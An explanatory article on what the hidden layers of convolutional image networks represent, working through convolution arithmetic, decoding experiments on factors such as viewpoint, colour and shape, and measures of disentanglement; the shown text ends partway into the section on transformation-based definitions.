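# What the hidden layers of convolutional networks represent, and whether such networks are black boxes

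## What a convolutional network computes, and the claim and complaint made about it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and applies a long series of simple arithmetic steps to produce a prediction, such as the name of the object in the picture. Engineers choose the steps, and a training procedure sets the numbers used in them, often millions, by adjusting them on labelled examples. CNNs were already being used to read zip codes and handwritten digits in the 1990s. They became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when one won by a wide margin in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognising what a photograph shows.

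People often claim that convolutional networks (CNNs) work so well because their middle layers reduce an image to the things that matter in it. People also often complain that nobody can say what all the numbers inside the networks are for. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) opens with both the claim and the complaint. If the claim is right, it should at least partly answer the complaint. Whether it does depends on what the middle layers of trained networks represent, and to ask that, one needs to know what the layers compute.

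### From pixels to a prediction

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The basic operation on these grids is convolution, which uses a filter (or kernel), a small grid of numbers called weights. The computer lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It then slides the filter along by a step and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole image.

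*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has an example small enough to check by hand:

```
input        filter       output
0 1 2        0 1          19 25
3 4 5        2 3          37 43
6 7 8
```

At the top left the filter covers the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. One step to the right it covers 1, 2, 4 and 5, which gives 0×1 + 1×2 + 2×4 + 3×5 = 25. The two lower positions give 37 and 43. (Strictly speaking this is cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the filter first. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out, the two are interchangeable when the filter is learned.)

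Those weights have no particular meaning, but the same chapter goes on to a filter that detects vertical edges. It has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, so it subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from that pixel. The test image has six rows and eight columns, with white (1) at both sides and black (0) across the four middle columns. The output is 1 where white changes to black from left to right, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. Turning the image on its side makes the edges horizontal, and the output is then 0 everywhere.

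The grid of values that one filter produces for one image is its activation map. A convolutional layer has many filters, and each of them, applied at every position of the image, is one unit of the layer. A layer with 96 filters has 96 units and produces 96 activation maps. (Usage varies here: some authors count every single position in every map as a separate "neuron".)

The network then usually adds a constant, the bias, to each sum and applies a nonlinearity, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative value with zero. In the edge example, ReLU would turn the −1s into zeros, so the unit would respond only to white-then-black edges. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

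After that, many networks apply pooling, which shrinks each activation map by keeping one number per small block, typically the largest value in each two-by-two block. Dumoulin and Visin credit pooling with "invariance to small translations", meaning that the output stays the same when the picture shifts a little. After ReLU, the edge map has six rows and seven columns, with 1s down the second column. Pooling reduces it to three by three, with 1s down the first column. Moving the black stripe one pixel to the left leaves the pooled map unchanged because the 1s stay inside their blocks, but moving it just one pixel to the right changes the pooled map because the 1s cross into the next blocks.

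Layers then stack. A unit in the second layer takes in the activation maps of the first layer instead of the pixels, so its filter needs a small grid of weights for every incoming map. Its value at position (x, y) is

A(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, i, j) · h(c, x + i, y + j))

where h(c, …) is incoming map number c, w holds the filter's weights, b is the bias, and the sum runs over all incoming maps and all positions (i, j) within the filter. Each further layer also widens the receptive field, the patch of the original image that can affect a unit's value at one position. Three stacked layers of three-by-three filters give a seven-by-seven patch, according to CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the lecture notes of a Stanford course on computer vision. The notes expect edges and blotches of colour in the first layer and, higher up, entire "honeycomb or wheel-like patterns".

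Older designs end with a few fully connected layers, in which every unit has its own weight for every value in the layer below. The last of these layers produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

### Where the millions of parameters come from

Applying the same filter at every position greatly reduces the number of weights. The CS231n notes give figures for the first layer of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Each of the layer's 96 filters covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights and a bias, and the layer has 34,944 parameters in all. The filters move four pixels at a time over an image 227 pixels wide, so each has (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along each side. With separate weights and biases at every position, the layer would need 105,705,600 parameters. Fully connected layers don't share weights in this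 way. In another example from the notes, a fully connected layer with 4,096 units that takes 512 maps of seven by seven values as input needs about 103 million weights.

These weights are learned by gradient descent rather than written by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs labelled images through the network and uses a loss function to measure how far the scores are from the right answers. It then uses calculus to find the gradient, which gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with more images. *Convolutions for Images* uses this method to find the edge filter's two weights from the striped image and the desired edge map. In one run, the weights after ten updates are 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 that a person would have chosen.

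In one respect, the example makes the method look better than it is, because it supplies the desired output of the filter being trained. In a full network, the labels specify only the final output. Nobody specifies what unit 138 of the fifth layer should respond to, or whether it should respond to anything a person could name, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The hidden representation of an image at one of these layers is the list of values of all the layer's units at all positions, treated as a single vector. In AlexNet's first layer, that vector has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 entries, while the image has 154,587. So if hidden layers summarise an image, the summary can be longer than the original. It must be a summary in some other sense, presumably one in which the useful properties are easier to extract.

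### The networks and the pictures

Research on hidden representations often uses four networks. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. In the 2012 contest, its top-5 error (how often the right label was missing from its five best guesses) was 16%, against 26% for the runner-up. VGG-16 follows the same plan with thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones (*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, 2026). InceptionV1, a Google design that many papers call GoogLeNet, applies filters of several sizes in parallel. ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, and this made networks of more than a hundred layers practical. ResNet versions, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, are named for their depth.

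Most of these networks learned from one of two collections of photographs, ImageNet or Places. The version of ImageNet that Zhou and colleagues use has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, mainly of objects. Places contains scenes, with labels such as kitchen, living room and coast. Places205 has 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and Places365 has 1.6 million in 365. Scene labels are useful to researchers because they don't mark which pixels belong to a lamp, so if a lamp detector appears inside a network trained on Places, the network was not directly trained to detect lamps.

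All four designs are at least ten years old, and CNNs now have a rival in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all the patches at once through an operation called attention. Transformers pulled ahead for a time. Newer CNNs with larger filters and updated training then recovered much of the advantage, according to the survey of the field in *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026). *VisionHOPE* (2026), which proposes a different kind of network, also acknowledges the "continued competitiveness" of convolutional designs. Applied work in 2026 uses both families. *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026), on grading diabetic eye disease, tests six networks widely used in medical imaging, four of them convolutional. Research on representations relies even more on the old designs. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), which compares networks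 with recordings of brain activity, uses two transformers and six CNN-based models, including AlexNet and VGG-16. A result about AlexNet may not hold for a CNN from the 2020s.

### The wording of the claim and the complaint

Zhou and colleagues open their abstract by claiming that recent deep CNNs succeed because training gives them hidden representations that "can summarize the important factors of variation behind the data". A factor of variation is a property that can change from image to image and helps determine the pixels, such as the class of the object, the viewpoint or the lighting. They then report critics' complaint that CNNs are black boxes that lack interpretability, since they have "millions of unexplained model parameters".

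That is the version of November 2017. The revised PDF of June 2018 drops the complaint from the abstract and mentions black boxes in its review of related work. The edit seems to matter little, since both the claim and the complaint were introductory remarks rather than findings. The paper's main subject is Network Dissection, a method that labels units by comparing their activation maps with image regions that people have labelled. The nearest it comes to testing the claim is a comparison across networks, in which those with more object-detecting units tended to do better on new classification tasks. This correlation leaves open whether the units caused the success.

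The complaint can't be about the number of parameters alone. AlexNet's first layer has 34,944 parameters, but one can print its 96 filters as small pictures and see that many of them are edges and blobs of colour. The parameters stop looking mysterious once they are grouped into units with a recognisable function. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units, or 1,376 in total. Much of the appeal of answering the complaint in terms of units is that labelling 1,376 of them is manageable, while explaining millions of weights one at a time is not.

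### Five premises

In their introduction Zhou and colleagues sketch how the answer would go. Suppose that a network's internal representation is at least partly disentangled, which means, roughly, that separate parts of it carry different factors. Then one way to understand the network is to find those parts and read the factors off. Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The hidden layers carry the factors of variation.
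2. They carry them separately.
3. The separate carriers are single units, as opposed to combinations of units.
4. The network relies on those units when it makes its predictions.
5. People can understand what the units respond to.

If all five are true, a list of labelled units starts to look like an account of how the network gets from an image to an answer. Researchers have tested each one, and the evidence follows in the same order.

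The premises need separate tests because none of them guarantees the next. The image itself satisfies the first one, in a weak sense, since whatever a network can work out about an object's class or viewpoint must already be in the pixels. The third can fail while the first two hold. For example, if a set of images differs only in lighting, L, and size, S, a layer could have two units with values L + S and L − S. Half the sum of the two values gives the lighting and half the difference gives the size, so the layer carries both factors in separate combinations. But neither unit alone indicates how bright the scene is. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that two representations can be equally good for classification and differ greatly in how interpretable their units are.

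The last two premises can fail just as easily. A unit might respond to lamps every time while the later layers give its output almost no weight. The label "lamp" would then be correct but explain almost nothing about the predictions. Or the network might depend heavily on a unit that responds to something people have no common word for. Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as a concept their method would miss.

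Some of these failures would be more serious than others. If factors are represented by combinations of units, researchers can look for those combinations, and the answer to the complaint still holds but takes more work to establish. If the network does not rely on the units that people can name, the labels describe the network without explaining its behaviour. Even if all five premises are true, they do not fully answer the complaint, because it was about parameters and the premises are about units. Labelling every unit in two neighbouring layers would not explain why the weights between them have the values they do.

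The MIT group was cautious about how much the argument shows. In *Network Dissection*, the project that introduced the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe interpretable units as a "hint" that deep networks "may not be completely opaque black boxes". They add that nobody yet fully understands whether, or how, such units are evidence of a disentangled representation.

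## Factors of variation, and which of them a trained network keeps

Take a collection of photographs of chairs. The type of chair differs from one picture to the next, and so do the viewpoint and the colour. Each of these properties is a factor of variation, and the usual way to write the idea down treats the image as the output of a function:

x = g(z1, z2, …, zk)

Here x is the image, each z is the value of one factor, and g is the process that turns those values into pixels. For the chairs, z1 could be the type, z2 the viewpoint and z3 the colour, and g would be the light, the lens and the camera. A real photograph has many more factors, including the lighting and other objects in the room. Changing only z2 changes many pixels, though the chair is the same. A network that classifies chairs by type must still recover z1 from x.

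The argument's first premise, that hidden layers carry such factors, is harder to test than it sounds because the formula doesn't specify what the factors are. Colour could be one factor, or three (the amounts of red, green and blue), or a different three (hue, saturation and brightness). "Type" could be a single label or a list of properties, such as the number of legs and whether the chair has arms. There is an obvious list of factors for pictures made by a computer graphics program, namely the program's settings, but not for photographs.

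Bengio, Courville and Vincent call the factors "a priori unknown" in *Representation Learning* (2012), a review that did much to spread the vocabulary. Their rough guide to finding them is that factors tend to change independently, and only a few change from one moment to the next. Walking around a chair, for example, changes the viewpoint but not the chair's type or colour. The guide fails when factors vary together. If every garden chair in the collection is white and every office chair is black, the pictures alone give no reason to treat type and colour as two factors.

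In practice, the researcher decides which properties count as factors, and usually picks ones that are easy to name and control. Evidence that a network keeps "the factors" is therefore evidence only about the factors the researcher chose. Zhou and colleagues' phrase "the important factors" requires a further choice, because importance depends on the task. Differences in viewpoint make it harder for a program to sort chairs by type, but a robot needs viewpoint information to pick a chair up. For a classifier, the only indication of importance during training is the label.

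### Three senses of "summarise"

The claim that a layer summarises the chair photographs might mean that the layer retains the factors, so that some calculation, however complicated, could recover the viewpoint from the layer's values. It might mean that the factors are linearly decodable, so that a weighted sum of those values is enough to recover them. Or it might mean that the layer discards the factors its task doesn't need. A layer used to name chair types should then keep the type and be invariant to the viewpoint, which means that turning the chair leaves the layer's values unchanged.

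Retention is too weak to be what anyone wants, because the pixels already hold whatever a network can work out from them. Information theory has a general version of this point, the data processing inequality. With h for the layer's values, which the network computes from the image x alone, it reads

I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x)

I(z; h) is the mutual information between a factor z and a layer h, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A layer can lose information about the image but can't add any. A network trained to colour in grey photographs has almost no units that detect colours, which is less surprising given that its input contains none. If summarising a factor meant retaining information about it, no hidden layer could do so better than the original image.

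A layer can, however, make information easier to extract. Suppose a crude picture shows a chair of brightness c against a background of brightness b, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the task is to tell whether the chair stands out. This can't be done by comparing a weighted sum of c and b with a threshold. It would require weights u and v and a threshold t such that u·c + v·b is above t exactly when c and b differ. The two pictures with contrast require u > t and v > t, the all-black picture requires 0 ≤ t, and the all-white one requires u + v ≤ t. But if u and v are both above t, their sum is above 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative. This contradicts the condition for the all-white picture. Requiring the sum to be below the threshold when c and b differ leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed.

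Two units with a ReLU solve the problem:

max(0, c − b) and max(0, b − c)

Their sum is 1 when the chair and background differ and 0 when they match. The layer has added no information, and it has lost some, because the all-black and all-white pictures both produce the values 0 and 0. But contrast, which no weighted sum of the pixels could compute, is now linearly decodable.

Another reason weighted sums are a sensible standard is that the final layer of a classifier computes one for each class, so such a layer could use a linearly decodable factor directly. A more powerful decoder might itself do most of the computation needed to recover the factor, in which case its success would be poor evidence about the layer. To run the test, researchers usually freeze the trained network, fit a linear decoder to the layer's values on some images and measure the decoder's accuracy on others.

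The more invariant a layer is to a factor, the less information about that factor can be decoded from it. In their review, Bengio and colleagues distinguish learning invariant features from learning to disentangle the factors, mainly by whether information is kept. An invariant layer has discarded the viewpoint of the chair, while a disentangled one keeps both the type and the viewpoint but represents them separately (the next section gives exact definitions). Bengio and colleagues prefer disentangling because it is often hard to know in advance which factors will matter, particularly when one set of features has to serve several tasks. They advise separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

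Either invariance or disentangling could produce a network that names chairs correctly from any side. The viewpoint should become unreadable in the later layers if training produces invariance, but stay readable if it produces something closer to disentangling.

### How much of each layer varies with viewpoint

Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, ran an experiment very similar to the chair experiment. They took 1,261 three-dimensional computer models of chairs, along with models of cars, sofas, toilets and beds, and rendered each one under controlled changes in rotation (36 angles), position in the picture (36 positions) and size (40 sizes). They showed the images to AlexNet, to a network of the same design trained on Places, and to CNN-S, a network from the Oxford group that also made VGG-16. They recorded the outputs of the last pooled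 convolutional layer (pool5) and the two fully connected layers before the class scores (fc6 and fc7).

Their method splits the layer's values into parts. For a chair of style s seen from viewpoint v, it writes

F(s, v) = A(s) + B(v) + Δ(s, v)

"Style" is their word for which individual model the picture shows. After subtracting the overall average, A(s) is the average of the layer's values for that chair over all viewpoints, and B(v) is the average for that viewpoint over all chairs. The remainder Δ covers whatever depends on the combination, such as an armchair that changes with rotation in ways a stool doesn't. The variances of the three parts add up to the total variance, so each part has a percentage share. Averaged over the five kinds of object and over rotation, position and size, the shares were:

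| Network and layer | Viewpoint | Style | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pool5 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| AlexNet, fc6 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AlexNet, fc7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| CNN-S, pool5 | 21.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% |
| CNN-S, fc7 | 12.3% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Places network, pool5 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 46.8% |
| Places network, fc7 | 17.8% | 49.4% | 32.9% |

From the earlier layers to the later ones, viewpoint's share falls and style's share rises, which fits the idea that later layers are more invariant to viewpoint. Viewpoint's share never gets close to zero, though. The remainder also shrinks, so style and viewpoint combine more simply in the later layers, which is a step towards separating them.

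From pool5 to fc7, the share of variance due to the object's colour rises from 23.4% to 34.9% in the Places network but barely changes in AlexNet, from 23.2% to 24.0%. The share due to the background's colour rises from 24.3% to 35.1% in the Places network and falls from 17.3% to 14.4% in AlexNet. Since the two networks have the same design, the difference presumably comes from what they learned to do. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the type of object, which would be a reason for a scene classifier to keep it.

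They also tried real photographs. They compared AlexNet's values for 1,000 photographs of chairs with its values for the rendered chairs, seen from 144 angles each, and took the closest match. The matching chair faced the right way, to within 20 degrees, for 60% of the photographs at pool5, 39% at fc6 and 26% at fc7. (A random guess at the compass direction would be that close about one time in nine.)

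This result is only weak evidence that the network loses viewpoint information. Two images match if their values are similar overall. Once style accounts for half of the variation, the closest match is likely to be a chair of the right style facing the wrong way, even if the direction can still be decoded perfectly from some other combination of values. The percentage shares have the same limitation. They measure how prominent a factor is relative to the others, and a factor can become less prominent without becoming harder to decode.

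The same caution applies to *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* by Pepik, Benenson and colleagues (2015). They studied R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions of a photograph and classifies each one from its CNN features. They used photographs of eleven kinds of object, including chairs, with matching 3D models, which gave the viewpoints. They grouped each layer's feature vectors into clusters and measured how mixed each cluster was. For instance, a layer would score perfectly on viewpoint if every cluster contained only chairs seen from one side.

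From the first layer to fc7, the clusters became steadily purer in object category, while they stayed about as mixed in horizontal viewing angle, vertical viewing angle and object shape as they were at the start. Pepik and colleagues conclude that the layers are "to some extent invariant" to these factors. But clustering picks up the largest differences between vectors, so a factor can be readable from the vectors and still have little effect on the clusters.

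The detector as a whole was not invariant. With AlexNet, GoogLeNet or VGG-16 inside it, it performed worse on objects less than 120 pixels high and on objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture. Spreading object sizes evenly through the training data improved performance on small objects by only a couple of points on a 100-point scale, and extra training examples did not help with objects that had medium or large parts cut off. Pepik and colleagues point out that small and partly hidden objects also cover fewer pixels, which gives the detector less information and confounds the comparison. Their results are still useful evidence against the idea that a CNN that recognises chairs must be insensitive to how the chair appears in the picture.

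### Position, size and pose become easier to read

A decoder fitted to a particular factor avoids the problem of prominence. In his Stanford lecture *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream*, Yamins (2025) describes an experiment of this kind that he published in 2016 with Hong, Majaj and DiCarlo. They trained a network to categorise objects, then fitted decoders to its layers to estimate each object's position, size and rotation.

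Estimates of an object's horizontal position improved at every layer of the network, alongside categorisation. This contradicts the standard view of the visual system, on which a layer gets better at category by getting worse at position. Yamins reports the same improvement for object size, rotation and every other property of interest that the researchers could measure in their test images. The estimates also improved during training, although the training rewarded only the correct category.

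A comparison with monkeys hints at why training can make a chair's position easier to read even when the training task doesn't involve position. When the team recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys looking at objects on complicated backgrounds, they could read position best from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that handles object recognition. With simple striped patches, the order reversed and a model of the first stage did best. Finding a striped patch on a plain background takes almost no processing, but finding a chair in a cluttered living room means telling which pixels belong to the chair, which is already much of the work of recognising it.

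This may also explain some of the difference between Yamins's results and Aubry and Russell's, whose renderings showed one object at a time without a room around it. Other work agrees with the 2016 experiment. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* finds that networks come to represent object location even when they are trained to categorise objects and not to locate them. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* describes units in the top layers of deep CNNs that respond to orientation without being selective for complex objects.

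Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured invariance and separation side by side, which makes their study the closest thing to a direct test of Bengio and colleagues' distinction. They made 100 base scenes and ten variations of each for four factors: the object's pose, the camera's viewpoint, the lighting and the background. For each factor they split the variance it causes in a layer into two parts. Part a lies along the directions in which the other factors also move the layer's values, and part b lies outside those directions. With c for the variance that the other factors cause, the two scores are

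factorisation = 1 − a/(a + b)

invariance = 1 − (a + b)/(a + b + c)

Suppose moving the camera around the chair causes variance 4, of which 1 lies in directions shared with the other factors, and the other factors cause variance 6. Factorisation is then 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and invariance is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If the variance due to the camera doubled, with all the increase outside the shared directions, factorisation would rise to 0.875 while invariance would fall to about 0.43.

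Trained networks with a wide range of designs and training methods had higher factorisation for all four factors in their final layers than an untrained ResNet-50. Invariance typically rose for background and lighting but fell for pose and viewpoint. So training typically made the final layers more sensitive to the side from which the camera sees the chair, but made that sensitivity interfere less with everything else the layers represent. The falling percentages that Aubry and Russell found don't contradict this, because they compared early and late layers of the same trained network, while Lindsey and Issa compared trained networks with an untrained one.

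### Factors that training weakens

It is hard to tell from photographs whether a network keeps a factor unrelated to the label, because nearly every property is correlated with some other property. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this problem by making their own images. Each showed one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, and 100 versions of every combination gave them 100,000 images. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name the shape, the texture or the colour, with the other two unrelated to the answer. Then they fitted linear decoders for all three properties. Training used seven values of each property, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

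The result hardest to reconcile with the claim about CNNs is that factors of variation can be decoded linearly from a layer before the network has had any training. When AlexNet's weights were random, decoders on its last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly, and shape and texture better than chance. Another set of pictures showed large letters made up of copies of a different small letter. Decoders on the same untrained layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

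Training made the property that the network had to name easier to decode, unless decoding was already perfect. The other two properties became harder to decode than in the untrained network, though decoding accuracy stayed above chance. For the chairs, this suggests that training a network to name the type would make type easier to decode and colour harder, without removing colour altogether.

This seems to conflict with the 2016 experiment, in which properties irrelevant to the label became more readable. The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested different kinds of properties. Working out an object's position and orientation overlaps with working out what it is, at least on a busy background, whereas the texture of one of Hermann and Lampinen's shapes doesn't help in naming its colour. Their training sets for these experiments also had only 3,430 images, far fewer than ImageNet,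 so the degree of suppression may not carry over to larger networks and datasets.

Hermann and Lampinen matched each shape to one colour, so that a network could predict every label from either property. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet. Shape was considerably less decodable, and in two layers it was less decodable than before training. When they matched shape with texture instead, shape was more decodable, at the expense of texture. In both cases, the property that was more decodable in the untrained networks was also more decodable after training. So if all the office chairs in a training set were black and all the garden chairs white, the network might learn to tell black from white and lose information about the chairs' shape, which most people would want it to learn.

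A network may even rely more on the less reliable of two features. Hermann and Lampinen trained a simpler, non-convolutional network whose input was 32 ones and zeros instead of a picture. Half of the input contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature, which depended on whether values differ, like the contrast between chair and background in the earlier example. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature agreed 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one. The easy feature could be decoded from the last hidden layer even when it was useless for predicting the label, but the hard one could be reliably decoded only when the network was using it.

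Later work has identified more influences on which features a network keeps. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses similar colours, textures and shapes. As its title indicates, the influences include the order in which a network learns the features and their position in the input.

### Factors that people would not choose

If ease matters this much, a network may not keep the factors that people use. In the best-known example, recounted by Hermann and Lampinen, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that standard ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. Such a network might classify a chair upholstered in a zebra pattern as a zebra. This bias isn't a fixed property of convolutional networks, since altering the training images to make them more varied reduces it. It isn't universal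 either, because networks favored shape over texture in Hermann and Lampinen's own images.

Geirhos and colleagues studied the answers that networks give, but the hidden layers show a different pattern. Hermann and Kornblith, whose work Hermann and Lampinen also describe, found that shape is more decodable than texture in the convolutional layers of a CNN trained on ImageNet. These layers contain information about shape that can be recovered with a weighted sum, yet the network's answers tend to follow texture. Someone who looked only at the hidden layers would have had good reason to expect the answers to follow shape.

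Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, besides visible features such as texture, networks pick up patterns that people can't see. They changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, but so that a trained network assigned each one to a different class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained only on these pictures still did much better than chance on ordinary photographs with ordinary labels. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary photographs.

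It matters who picks the factors, because every decoding experiment described above began with a list of properties that researchers could name, such as viewpoint, colour, position and shape. These experiments can show whether a layer carries a property on the list, but not whether the list is complete. Ilyas and colleagues' result is good evidence that it isn't.

### Whether success depends on the summary

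Zhou and colleagues describe the causal claim that CNNs perform well *because* their hidden layers summarise the important factors. For one factor, the class itself, this is true almost by construction. The class scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's values, so the network can only classify well if the class is linearly decodable from that layer. Pepik and colleagues write that the clean separation of categories in the higher layers explains the network's strong recognition performance, but almost any network with accurate class scores would show that separation.

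This is less clear for the other factors. In the 2016 experiment, categorisation and the estimates of position and size improved together during training. We would expect this if the network needed position to find the category, but also if both were by-products of separating objects from their backgrounds. Untrained networks carry several of the factors but can't classify anything, so carrying them is not enough for success. A decoder can also read a factor that the network doesn't use, as Hermann and Lampinen's experiment showed with an easy but useless feature.

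To go beyond correlation, Lindsey and Issa altered the representation in recordings from 128 sites in each of two areas of the monkey visual cortex. They rotated the data mathematically so that the differences between objects overlapped more with the differences between pictures of the same object, while keeping the degree of invariance the same. Decoding of object identity became much less accurate in both areas. The same geometry applies to any network layer that feeds a weighted sum. If turning a chair moves the layer's values in the same direction as swapping a stool for an armchair, the score for "armchair" will depend on which way the chair is facing.

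So a classifier needs to stop the viewpoint from interfering with the type, but it doesn't need to keep the viewpoint. It could classify the chairs just as well from a layer that had discarded the viewpoint completely. Training nevertheless happens to produce networks that keep the viewpoint, and keep it fairly separate from the type, though their accuracy doesn't require this.

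## What it means for a representation to be disentangled

The literature uses "disentangled" for two ways a network can keep a chair's viewpoint separate from its type. In both, moving the camera shifts a layer's values in directions that other factors leave alone, so Lindsey and Issa's factorisation score is high. Such a direction may lie along one unit or mix hundreds of them. Anyone who hopes to understand a network by labelling its units one at a time needs it to lie along one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that no formal definition of the term is widely accepted.

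Bengio and colleagues describe disentanglement as a goal but give no test for it. Light sources, shapes and materials interact to produce an image, and a shadow can look just like the edge of an object. A disentangled representation would separate these factors. Bengio and colleagues don't specify whether each factor should correspond to a unit, a group of units or a direction. Locatello and colleagues give the usual, stricter reading, which is that a change in one factor should change one entry of the representation.

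### Two factors in two units

The layer described earlier, which carried lighting, L, and size, S, only as a sum and a difference, is a rotated version of a disentangled one. Take chair pictures that differ only in these two factors, both measured from their averages. A layer with one unit equal to L and another equal to S is disentangled by anybody's standard. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

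u1 = (L − S)/√2

u2 = (L + S)/√2

| Picture | L | S | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, large chair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Bright, small chair | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Dim, large chair | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Dim, small chair | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

A linear decoder can still recover both factors exactly, but u1 is 0 for both a bright, large chair and a dim, small one. If L and S are independent and have equal variance, each unit has a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with each factor, so neither unit tracks one factor more than the other.

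### Scores that depend on single units

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, turn the strict reading into numbers. Their method needs images with known factors, such as the settings of a graphics program. They fit one decoder per factor and record R(i, j), the importance of unit i for decoding factor j. For a linear decoder, this is the size of the unit's weight, after rescaling all the variables to the same variance. Each unit's importances are then divided by their total, to give shares:

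P(i, j) = R(i, j) / Σk R(i, k)

The disentanglement score of unit i is one minus the entropy of its shares, where entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

D(i) = 1 + Σj P(i, j) log P(i, j)

The base of the logarithm is the number of factors. The score is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average weighted by how much the decoders use each unit. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's shares across the units, and is 1 when only one unit matters for the factor. The third measure, informativeness, is the decoders' prediction error.

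In the unrotated layer, disentanglement and completeness are both 1 and the error is 0. In the rotated layer, every weight is 0.71 in size, all the shares are one half, and both scores fall to 0 while the error stays at 0. Turning the axes by only 10 degrees gives shares of about 0.85 and 0.15, which lowers disentanglement to 0.39.

A layer can also score well on one measure and worse on the other. If a layer has four units, two that copy L and two that copy S, its disentanglement is 1 because no unit mixes the factors. Its completeness is only 0.5 if the decoders use both copies of each factor equally.

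Eastwood and Williams tested the scores on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot, which varied in horizontal angle, vertical angle and the amounts of red, green and blue. They compared four ways of turning an image into ten numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the pixels vary most. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them, under a penalty that favours independent numbers. The β-VAE increases that penalty. InfoGAN learns to generate images from such numbers so that a second network can recover the numbers from the images. The scores below come from linear decoders and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

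| Method | Disentanglement, linear | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, linear | Completeness, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The VAE's ten numbers are the same in both columns, but their disentanglement score rises from 0.67 to 0.86 when the decoder changes, so the score partly measures the decoder. The score also depends on which factors are listed. A representation with separate units for hue, saturation and brightness would score lower here, because the renderer's settings happened to be red, green and blue.

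The teapot's horizontal angle causes a different problem. Because 359 degrees is next to 0, no single number can track the angle through a full turn without a jump. Eastwood and Williams found several entries that resembled sines and cosines of the angle, which is a sensible way to represent a circle but lowers the completeness score.

### A definition based on transformations

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, avoid that problem by starting from changes to the world instead of a list of properties. In their example, an object can move left, right, up or down on a grid and step through a circle of colours. When it leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the other. Every change can be undone, and any two in a row amount to another allowed change, so the changes form a mathematical group, G. G splits into three subgroups, one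 each for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

Write f(w) for the representation of the world in state w, and g·w for the state after change g. The definition requires, first of all, that every change to the world has a matching change to the representation:

g·f(w) = f(g·w)

The definition then requires the representation's vector space to split into independent parts, one for each subgroup, so that a colour change alters the colour part and leaves both position parts unchanged. A linear version, which *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) develops further, also requires each change to act on its part as a matrix multiplication. For example, on a grid N squares wide, the pair cos(2πx/N) and sin(2πx/N) can represent the horizontal position x. A step to the right then rotates this pair by a fixed angle.

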